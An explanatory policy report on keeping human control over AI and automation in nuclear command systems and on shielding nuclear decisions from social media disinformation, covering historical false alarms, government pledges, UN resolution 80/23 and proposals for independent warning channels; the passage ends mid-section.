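# Policies to limit automation in nuclear decision-making and to keep social media from influencing it

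## How nuclear decisions are made and where software and social media enter

In nuclear decision-making, a state's leaders judge whether an attack is under way, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send orders to the forces that hold them. The people, procedures, sensors and networks involved make up the state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Computers have been part of NC3 since the Cold War, and nuclear-armed states are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems that collect intelligence, warn of attack and advise leaders. Leaders and the public also now follow international crises on social media. Governments and researchers have proposed limits on what a state may automate, and procedures or regulation to shield nuclear decisions from false or inflammatory material online.

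The United States has published more about its NC3 than other nuclear-armed states have, so it is the usual example. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites an estimate that US NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. All of them must meet two requirements, which Hays (2026) describes as the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work without that order.

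### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear decision-making begins before any weapon is fired, with intelligence analysts watching for signs of preparation, such as mobile missiles leaving their bases or strategic forces going on heightened alert. Their reports affect how officers and leaders interpret any later alarm.

If a missile takes off, satellites detect the infrared heat of its motor shortly afterwards, and ground-based radars track the missile some minutes later. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles must confirm an attack warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators on a series of alarms, explains that satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch can also pick up similar heat from other events in the atmosphere and on the ground.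 A radar is unlikely to mistake the same event for a missile.

Officers at several command posts then assess the data and confer. In 1980 these conferences had three levels:

- a missile display conference, in which duty officers looked at an unusual reading
- a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- a missile attack conference, which brought in the president.

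Nearly all alarms ended at the lowest level of conference. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, and 78 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. They found only four threat assessment conferences across 1979 and 1980, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place. Hays describes a similar series of escalating conferences in the present system.

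The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase containing war plans, authentication codes and communications equipment. The president confirms his identity with codes on a card and chooses from options that planners prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted order and sends it over several channels at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. Crews check the order against sealed codes, and two people must confirm it and act on it together. Electronic locks on most of the weapons add a last barrier. Once a land-based missile has left its silo, nobody can disable it.

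Less is publicly known about the Russian chain of command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes an electronic network called Kazbek, which sends alerts to three briefcases. In the mid-1990s, President Yeltsin held one, and the defence minister and the chief of the general staff held the other two.

### How many minutes there are

A long-range missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast in about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). If the president wants to retaliate before the attack damages US weapons or the command system, every step from identifying the attack to launching has to fit into that time. Mechanical and administrative steps take up some of it, and analysts estimate that the president would have less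 than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

The time to decide can be even shorter. On 3 October 1979, a radar signal on the US west coast indicated a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, at four in the morning. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom said afterwards that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

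These limits follow largely from one option, launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after a warning of attack and before the incoming weapons land. (Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.) The argument for it is that an attacker who can destroy missiles in their silos, or the command system that directs them, may be tempted to try, and a state removes that temptation if it can launch before they are destroyed. But the state might also respond to an attack that never happened, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated 2024) notes that some analysts outside government want the United States to give up prompt launch for this reason. The alternative is to wait out the attack and strike back with whatever survives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*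 explains that this gives a president more time and makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it means accepting nuclear detonations on US soil first. The United States deliberately leaves its choice unclear. According to Hays, its plans contain elements of both approaches.

Leaders would have more time for many nuclear decisions. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that in some crises they would have days or weeks to deliberate.

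### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack used for testing appeared on live warning displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, and at other command posts. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false, and they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

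Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom forwarded (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received sensor data directly and noticed the mismatch within a minute. The threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert that day, but Brown told Carter less than two weeks later that no nuclear forces had raised their alert.

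A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980. It was in a device that formatted NORAD's messages to the other command posts. Those messages normally showed zeros for the number of attacking missiles, but the chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

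Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's screens received their data by another route and never showed an attack. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. But the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and a Soviet land-based missile would have landed by then. Engineers installed an automatic check to stop the false data, but it did not catch the fault when it returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

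One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was called at about three in the morning with a report of an all-out attack by 2,200 missiles. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when another caller told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of the call better, because the first false display on 3 June appeared at 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

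Reflected sunlight triggered a false alarm in new Soviet satellites on 26 September 1983. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. A computer at a command centre near Moscow reported one American launch with "high reliability", and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his commanders that the alarm was false. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, and he did not trust the new satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

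In an interview with Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Alerts moved up the Soviet chain of command automatically, and Petrov was several layers below anyone who could order a launch. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would have fired only after direct evidence of nuclear detonations on Soviet soil.

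Brown was reassured by the American alarms, concluding that computers will fail again and people will catch the failures. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is less sure. He argues that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Hart and Goldwater also questioned whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that arrived mixed with bad data. In all three years, human judgement worked because the system gave the people who doubted the alarm a second source to check it against. The American officers could compare a computer's output with sensor readings that had not passed through it, and Petrov could wait for the radars.

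### Degrees of automation

Three phrases describe the human role in automated weapons systems. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person authorises the action, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself but a person can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene.

These phrases fit the moment of launch best, but software enters the chain much earlier. At the lowest level of automation, it sorts and combines data. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that NORAD's Pathfinder program merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. At the next level, software interprets data. Missile warning systems already use fixed rules to identify a launch and calculate its path, then pass the result to human operators to validate.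 Above that, decision-support software ranks or recommends options for the person who decides, for instance by comparing possible responses to an attack. At the highest level, software would issue the order or fire the weapon.

A state can keep a human in the loop at the top of this scale and automate nearly everything beneath it. Most official pledges concern the launch decision and leave open how much information software may select or interpret before the president sees anything. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias. Shanahan, a retired US general, is more worried about software outside the nuclear system, in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons, because leaders may not know that it has shaped what they are told. Pathfinder's merged picture lets operators assess threats faster, but an operator who sees only that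 picture cannot make the comparison that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

The word "AI" causes confusion here. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear systems for decades. Shanahan, writing in the same month, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. Much of the difference comes from how they define AI, since Mishra and Reiner include older rule-based programs, in which the same input always gives the same output.

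The best-known system near the top of the scale is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1984. Soviet planners developed it because they feared that an American strike on the leadership and the central command posts would leave nobody able to order retaliation. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. If set conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with political and military leaders, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

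On this description, humans were still in the loop, but they would have been a few officers, cut off from everyone above them and acting on conditions set in advance. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the design "put launch orders in the hands of a few, with so much automation". Perimeter may have been operational as late as the early 1990s. Outsiders do not know how it has changed since then or how much of it now works without people, and the National Security Archive expects only Russian declassification to settle the question. Perimeter is therefore weak evidence for claims about what Russia automates today.

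### How social media can reach a nuclear decision

Social media has no formal place in this chain. In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with today's platforms to show how social media could still affect decisions. Their argument implies four ways this could happen.

A president with a phone sees raw social media posts alongside assessments that intelligence agencies have checked. Jablanski and colleagues expect this to matter most with impulsive leaders. US presidents have also used their own accounts to announce policy and to court or belittle other governments, and a public threat is hard to withdraw.

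**Public pressure on the leader.** Jablanski and colleagues cite research finding that the public strongly disapproves of inaction after a provocation. Kennedy had days to deliberate before he told Americans about the missiles in Cuba. If images of the missile sites had already been circulating on social media, he might have faced demands for an invasion while his advisers were still working out alternatives.

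**Open-source material in intelligence and warning.** Analysts use public posts and commercial satellite images as open-source intelligence, which can reveal threats sooner. In the imagined version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, amateur investigators find the missiles four days before Kennedy actually learned of them. But open-source material can also be forged. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of leaders, or use language models to produce disinformation that manipulates the indicators warning analysts rely on.

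Foreign governments monitor the posts of leaders and their subordinates for clues to intentions. They may take a boast meant for domestic voters as a threat, or wrongly conclude from a forged or misread post that a leader has made a decision. False stories can also mislead the government that spread them. Jablanski and colleagues describe Russian arms control negotiators who came to believe their own side's disinformation about US missile defence sites in Europe.

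All four routes are plausible but not proven. The Cuban example is a thought experiment, and Jablanski and colleagues concede that the psychological findings behind it are suggestive and that the causal mechanisms need more study. Social media may reveal existing opinions and divisions more than it creates them.

### Why the two dangers belong together

Automation and social media both affect what information a leader has and how much time there is to consider it. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, list both decision time and disinformation among the issues facing American NC3. Hays notes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, giving leaders and advisers more time to confer. A badly designed system could pass on an error faster than anyone can check it. Social media can give a leader true information early, or false information along with a demand for an immediate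 response.

Social media would have most of its effect in the days of a crisis before any missile warning, while warning software matters most in the minutes after one. Social media could still affect how people respond to an alarm, because they judge it partly by what they already expect. Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because he expected an attack to involve hundreds, and the American officers of 1979 and 1980 saw false warnings when no acute crisis was under way. People would be much readier to believe the same false display after a week of forged videos and public calls for retaliation.

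## Pledges and UN resolutions on human control of nuclear weapons

The simplest limit on automation is a rule that no machine may decide to use a nuclear weapon. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported some version of this rule. But when the UN General Assembly demanded human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025, none of the 118 states that voted in favour had nuclear weapons. Governments disagree about how much of a nuclear decision the rule should cover and whether states without nuclear weapons have any say in the rule.

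### The case for a simple rule

People with very different views of nuclear weapons support the rule. Shanahan, the retired US general, says such decisions "should remain the sole domain of human leaders". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

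The rule requires a government to give up very little. It can keep all its weapons, sensors and computers, and can go on adding AI to most of them. Britain's 2022 version applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Leaders also keep their power, since the rule protects their authority to decide.

The principle of human control is also easy to understand. A limit on warning software would need technical definitions and some knowledge of systems that states keep secret. In November 2026, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, stated the principle in one sentence, saying that humans, and never AI, must make any decision involving weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*).

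Rivals can accept the rule because it favours none of them. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, invited China and Russia to match the position of the United States, Britain and France. China's president endorsed a version of that position six months later. Shanahan cites that agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

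Supporters also expect the rule to lead to further measures. Writing in January 2026 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani think imposing direct constraints on nuclear-armed states is unrealistic. They expect norms and confidence-building measures to develop gradually if states keep discussing the subject, and call the General Assembly's resolution a "first stepping stone".

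A pledge is weak evidence of restraint, however, if the government making it never meant to automate the launch decision and so gives up nothing. The pledge would matter most if a state later came under pressure to hand more of the decision to machines, as Soviet planners did when they developed Perimeter.

### The pledges from 2021 to 2026

The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, collects the official wording in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which it last reviewed in July 2026. The earliest text dates from 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, proposed that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The commission also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and with China how AI affects crisis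 stability.

The commission predicted in its report that, before a human gave that authorisation, AI would help "automate some of the intermediate stages of the decision process" between a sensor and the weapon that fires. Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director, quotes this passage in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and notes that it concerned both nuclear and conventional operations.

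Britain made its pledge in its defence AI strategy in June 2022 and encouraged other nuclear states to follow. That August, Britain, France and the United States made a joint commitment in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Russia and China are the only other states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. In October the Biden administration used similar wording in its Nuclear Posture Review, which set out US nuclear policy. Its pledge covered decisions to begin and to end nuclear use.

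A 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI produced the Blueprint for Action, which repeats the three governments' formula almost word for word. Pakistan endorsed it, as did Britain, France and the United States.

China was slower to join. *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, published in The Diplomat in July 2024, explained why a joint pledge had little appeal for Beijing as a negotiating point. The United States had already made the commitment, both alone and with its allies, so it would concede little by repeating it with China, while China risked appearing to have been talked into an American position.

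Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed on a statement affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They also discussed the risks of military AI more generally. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) discusses the statement. It is the only pledge on the association's list that two rival nuclear powers made together.

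Other governments also made statements. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. China addressed human control again in a white paper on arms control in November 2025, and India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, gave an assurance on the subject to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026. Three of the five recognised nuclear powers discussed it in their national reports to the 2026 NPT review conference. France referred to its 2022 commitment, and Russia described its own practice. The Trump administration reaffirmed that a human would stay in the loop, so the US has kept its position through a change of president and party. The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

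The main official texts differ in what they place under human control:

| Date | Government | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons, through "human political control" at all times |
| August 2022 | Britain, France, United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | The same actions, for the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use |
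| November 2024 | China, United States | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | The "execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use |
| After December 2024 | Pakistan | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems", with humans taking "ultimate responsibility" |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
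| 2026 | Russia | The field of nuclear weapons, where human judgement plays "a decisive role" |
| May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing" the president's decisions, "in all cases" |

### How much of a decision the wording covers

The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes this from the wider matter of putting AI into NC3, which the two presidents did not address. The British, French and American formula of 2022 also covers the steps before and after the decision. "Informing" includes assessing a warning and preparing options, and "executing" includes sending the order, checking it against sealed codes and launching.

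Suppose a state used software instead of officers to compare sensor readings and judge whether an attack was real. The software would send the president its judgement and a ranked list of responses, and the president would choose one. The state would still be keeping the Biden-Xi pledge, because a human had made the decision. The arrangement would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 formula, since few actions could be more critical to informing a decision than judging whether an attack is under way. Officers doing this work caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

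The same difference appears after the decision. If software verified the president's codes and fired the missiles without a crew, the president would still have made the decision, but no human would have taken part in carrying out the order.

Under section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This protects the role of the launch crews but gives no comparable protection to the officers who assess warnings.

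The pledges also differ over which humans must be in control. Britain promises political control, the US texts refer to the president, and Russia's report mentions strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The Biden-Xi statement and India's assurance require only that a human be in control. Leaving the launch to Perimeter's bunker crew might satisfy a rule that a human must decide, but it would be hard to reconcile with a promise of political control.

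Even the 2022 formula lets each government decide for itself which actions are "critical". The three governments also promised "human control and involvement", but involvement could mean anything from an independent assessment to a quick look at a screen. The US report of 2026 drops the reference to critical actions and promises a human in the loop "in all cases". This could be stricter, because it covers every action, or looser, because a single person somewhere in the process might be enough.

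Planning is another uncertain area. Kimball warns that the speed of AI may weaken human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. Software that helps planners write the president's options could shape the choice long before a crisis. A government could call that "informing" the decision or treat it as routine staff work.

Military use of AI is growing alongside the pledges. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the mission of US Strategic Command, where they help analyse large amounts of data. Two months later the US government repeated its promise of a human in the loop. Both statements can be true if people properly check what the software produces, or if the government does not count most of this analysis as informing the president's decision.

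### Proposals to put the rule into US law

A new president can replace a predecessor's posture review or disown a joint statement, so some Americans want a statute requiring human control. The Diplomat reported in 2024 that lawmakers from both parties had introduced legislation to prevent AI from initiating a nuclear launch. An essay from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a US foreign policy group, recommends a federal law requiring a human in the loop, along with international cooperation and work on AI safety.

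Section 1638 makes the principle the declared policy of the United States, but its wording, that AI "should not compromise" the principle, is weaker than a prohibition. A firm ban would be harder for a later president to drop and might reassure other governments more than a sentence in a policy document, though it would still bind only the United States.

Such a law would also have to define "human in the loop." In 2012 the Department of Defense described this as a person whose "selection and authorization" a weapons system needs before it can engage specific targets. That definition helps little in deciding how far software may filter a warning or rank a president's options, because those steps come before any weapon selects or engages a target.

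### General Assembly resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons have pressed for a wider rule. Mexico led the effort, and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it in sponsoring a draft dated 16 October 2025, according to the United Nations' record of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly:

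1. demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone
2. urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that keep such AI-enabled systems under human control and stop them from starting a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other states voluntarily how they apply those policies
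3. stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, through disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums
4. places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session.

The first paragraph is broader than the pledges because it applies to the command systems themselves, including everything from warning satellites to the radios that carry orders. It covers systems with and without AI, so a state could not avoid it by arguing that its software is ordinary automation. The second paragraph covers only systems that integrate AI, but it calls for states to publish a policy and some account of how they implement it. States may withhold whatever they consider necessary for national security.

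In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern that AI could distort the information behind a decision and shorten the time to respond, and that malfunctions, intrusions or made-up outputs could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It took note of the Biden-Xi statement and of the French and British commitment, and urged similar declarations. It also said that steps to reduce nuclear risk do not replace disarmament.

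The resolution is not legally binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a publication by disarmament campaigners, lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the Central African Republic joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

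Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, which demanded human control of nuclear weapons. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, even though Pakistan had urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse human control.

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed both resolutions. Britain and France opposed resolution 80/23 but not the general one, so they were not rejecting all UN discussion of military AI. The United States opposed the general resolution in 2025 after supporting a similar one in 2024.

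The nuclear-armed states gave various reasons for their votes, including that the text neglected the benefits of AI. Mennesson and Harjani think these states also wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create about how states should behave. The votes alone cannot confirm this, because the stated reasons could also explain them. But Britain, France and the United States had already promised human involvement in critical actions, so opposition to that principle probably does not explain their votes.

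Others expect less from the resolution. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes it as a cautious move towards risk reduction. Rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons limit what it can achieve.

### Attempts to go further in 2026

The NPT review conference gave the five recognised nuclear powers an opportunity to turn their separate pledges into a common one. It ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, according to WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The pledges in the American, French and Russian national reports remained statements by individual governments.

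The conference took place after New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, had expired earlier that year. Kimball told an assembly of Nobel laureates in July that tensions between nuclear-armed states were rising and that a new arms race had begun. In his view this makes limits on AI more urgent, though it also makes them harder to negotiate.

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in autumn 2026. Mexico was still promoting its initiative that November, when Velasco spoke about it after a banking conference in Madrid. He referred to weapons of mass destruction, a broader category than nuclear weapons.

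On 4 December 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the parties also called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned against bringing AI and other new technologies into nuclear command systems. The treaty, in force since January 2021, bans nuclear weapons for the 75 states that have joined it. Another 26 states that had signed but not ratified the treaty took part in the conference, as did 46 observers, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

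All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the appeal came only from governments without nuclear weapons. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the meeting had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. She cited a new British inquiry into the country's nuclear test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. Even if the conference prompted both steps, they concerned harm from past explosions, so they are weak evidence on whether outside pressure can change how a state runs its command systems.

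### What the nuclear powers have not settled

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations. It also found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. The association considers the pledges meaningful first steps, but says they do not fully address the risks researchers have identified.

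Mennesson and Harjani list questions that states have not answered, including how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how to hold each other to account while keeping most details of their command systems secret. Resolution 80/23 uses both "control" and "oversight" without defining either. One government could claim to exercise oversight by reviewing its software once a year, while another might think oversight requires an officer to check each warning.

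In its comments to the United Nations on military AI, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Pakistan used that phrase when it endorsed the principle. An agreement that included both countries would need either a shared definition or wording vague enough to avoid the problem.

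Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams saw a need for parallel glossaries, one by each side, so that each could understand what the other meant. This is a more modest aim than agreeing on a single definition, and the result does not commit either government.

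In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, suggested steps for the two governments. It discusses which uses of AI in national security should be acceptable, a much broader subject than the one decision that Biden and Xi addressed in Lima.

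## Proposals to limit automation in intelligence and warning

Critics of the pledges on human control argue that most of them cover too little, because a leader who receives distorted information can take part in a decision without controlling it. They want limits on the software that collects intelligence, assesses warnings and prepares options.

Shanahan warns that AI could create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. He thinks governments already understand the danger of automating launch authority and could prohibit it fairly easily. Errors that spread from one system to another are harder to notice, and in a crisis nobody may have time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm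 decision-makers with information.

Many specialists share this concern. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US research group, put its nuclear questions to 42 experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 62% ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. The survey had a small sample and measured opinion.

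AI could also make warnings more reliable. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how officers process and verify information. Most of the proposals therefore allow AI in warning and intelligence but try to control where and how states use it.

### What a second alarm is worth

Shared software could weaken a warning system without making any sensor less accurate. Suppose the chance of an attack, before any alarm, is 1 in 10,000. A satellite system and a radar system each detect 99% of real attacks, and each gives a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions when there is no attack. These numbers are illustrative because states keep the real ones secret.

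Over 10 million such occasions, there would be 1,000 real attacks. The satellites would detect 990 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A satellite alarm by itself would therefore mean only a 9% chance of attack. Most alarms would be false because attacks are so rare, even though the satellites raise a false alarm on only one in a thousand quiet occasions.

If the radar's errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the radar will confirm 980 of the 990 real attacks and repeat only about 10 of the false alarms. When both systems raise an alarm, the chance of an attack would then be 99%. The rule of dual phenomenology depends on this independence.

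Now suppose both systems pass their data through the same software, which makes the radar channel repeat half of the satellites' false alarms. Officers would see the same two alarms, but the chance of attack would be only 16%.

| What officers see | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Both alarms, independent errors | 980 | 10 | 99% |
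| Both alarms, half of the false alarms shared | 980 | 5,000 | 16% |

Even a small overlap in false alarms makes two alarms much weaker evidence of an attack. If the radar channel repeated a tenth of the satellites' false alarms, alarms from both would mean about a 49% chance of attack. If it repeated half of them, the chance would be 16%, and better sensors would not make up for the loss, since halving each system's false alarm rate would raise the chance only to 28%. Policy should therefore keep the confirming channels independent, even if merging them would make each one a little more accurate.

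The result also depends on the starting estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, which leaders would base largely on intelligence. If faulty analysis convinced them that the chance was 1 in 100, they would take a single satellite alarm to mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 9%, even though the warning system had worked exactly as before. This is a strong reason to extend any limits on automation to intelligence software.

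### Functions closed to AI

The most direct proposal is to list tasks that AI may not perform. In February 2026, more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports, they divided the possible uses into eight groups:

- research and development
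- monitoring, including early warning
- support for decisions
- planning and targeting
- communications
- diagnostics and maintenance
- management of forces, such as training and logistics
- direction of forces, up to automated launch.

Participants thought decision support could carry extreme risk and research might carry less. The federation suggests starting with uses such as maintenance and finding software vulnerabilities, and setting clear limits on AI in launch-related functions. It also wants to prevent "function creep", in which a tool is gradually used for more sensitive work. For example, a state might install software to predict faults in its own missiles, then use it in a crisis to estimate for the president how many missiles would survive an attack.

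Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposed two prohibitions in July 2026. States would have to keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, so that none of its output could reach a weapon by itself. They would also be barred from using AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new targets after a nuclear war had begun.

Physical separation is easy to explain, and a state that never planned to connect the two systems would lose little. But separation would not stop a false warning from persuading a president. The ban on AI targeting would have more effect on what a president sees, but it would also have greater drawbacks, because planners would work more slowly and might have fewer options ready that suited the crisis. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that algorithm-generated menus of options would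 leave out creative solutions that people might find.

### Separate data and software for each warning channel

Saltini and Pan recommend defence in depth, the nuclear power industry's practice of layering safety systems that are very unlikely to fail at the same time. For a warning system, this would mean giving the satellite and radar channels different software and training data. Officers would also need a way to see each sensor's readings before any program merged them, as NORAD's staff had in June 1980.

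The state would have to pay for and maintain two systems. It would also lose some of the benefit of combining data, since software that analyzes all the readings together can find patterns that no single sensor shows. One compromise is to keep the merged picture but let officers check it against a separate display of the original readings.

Requiring stricter confirmation also means missing more attacks. In the example above, one sensor misses 1% of attacks, but a rule requiring both sensors to raise an alarm misses about 2%. Some states may find this hard to accept. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report, that fear of missing a stealthy or very precise strike could lead states to automate faster.

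Separate software may also fail in the same way. Su and colleagues point out that there have been very few nuclear crises for a model to learn from. Two teams of developers might therefore train their systems on similar simulated attacks and build in the same mistakes. Testers would have to measure how often the two channels fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

### Limits on generative models and agents

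Generative models, which produce text, images and other material, could influence a nuclear decision even when used well outside the nuclear system. An analyst might use one to summarise reports on troop movements. Another office could include the summary in a wider assessment, and nuclear planners could rely on that assessment without knowing that a model had written part of it.

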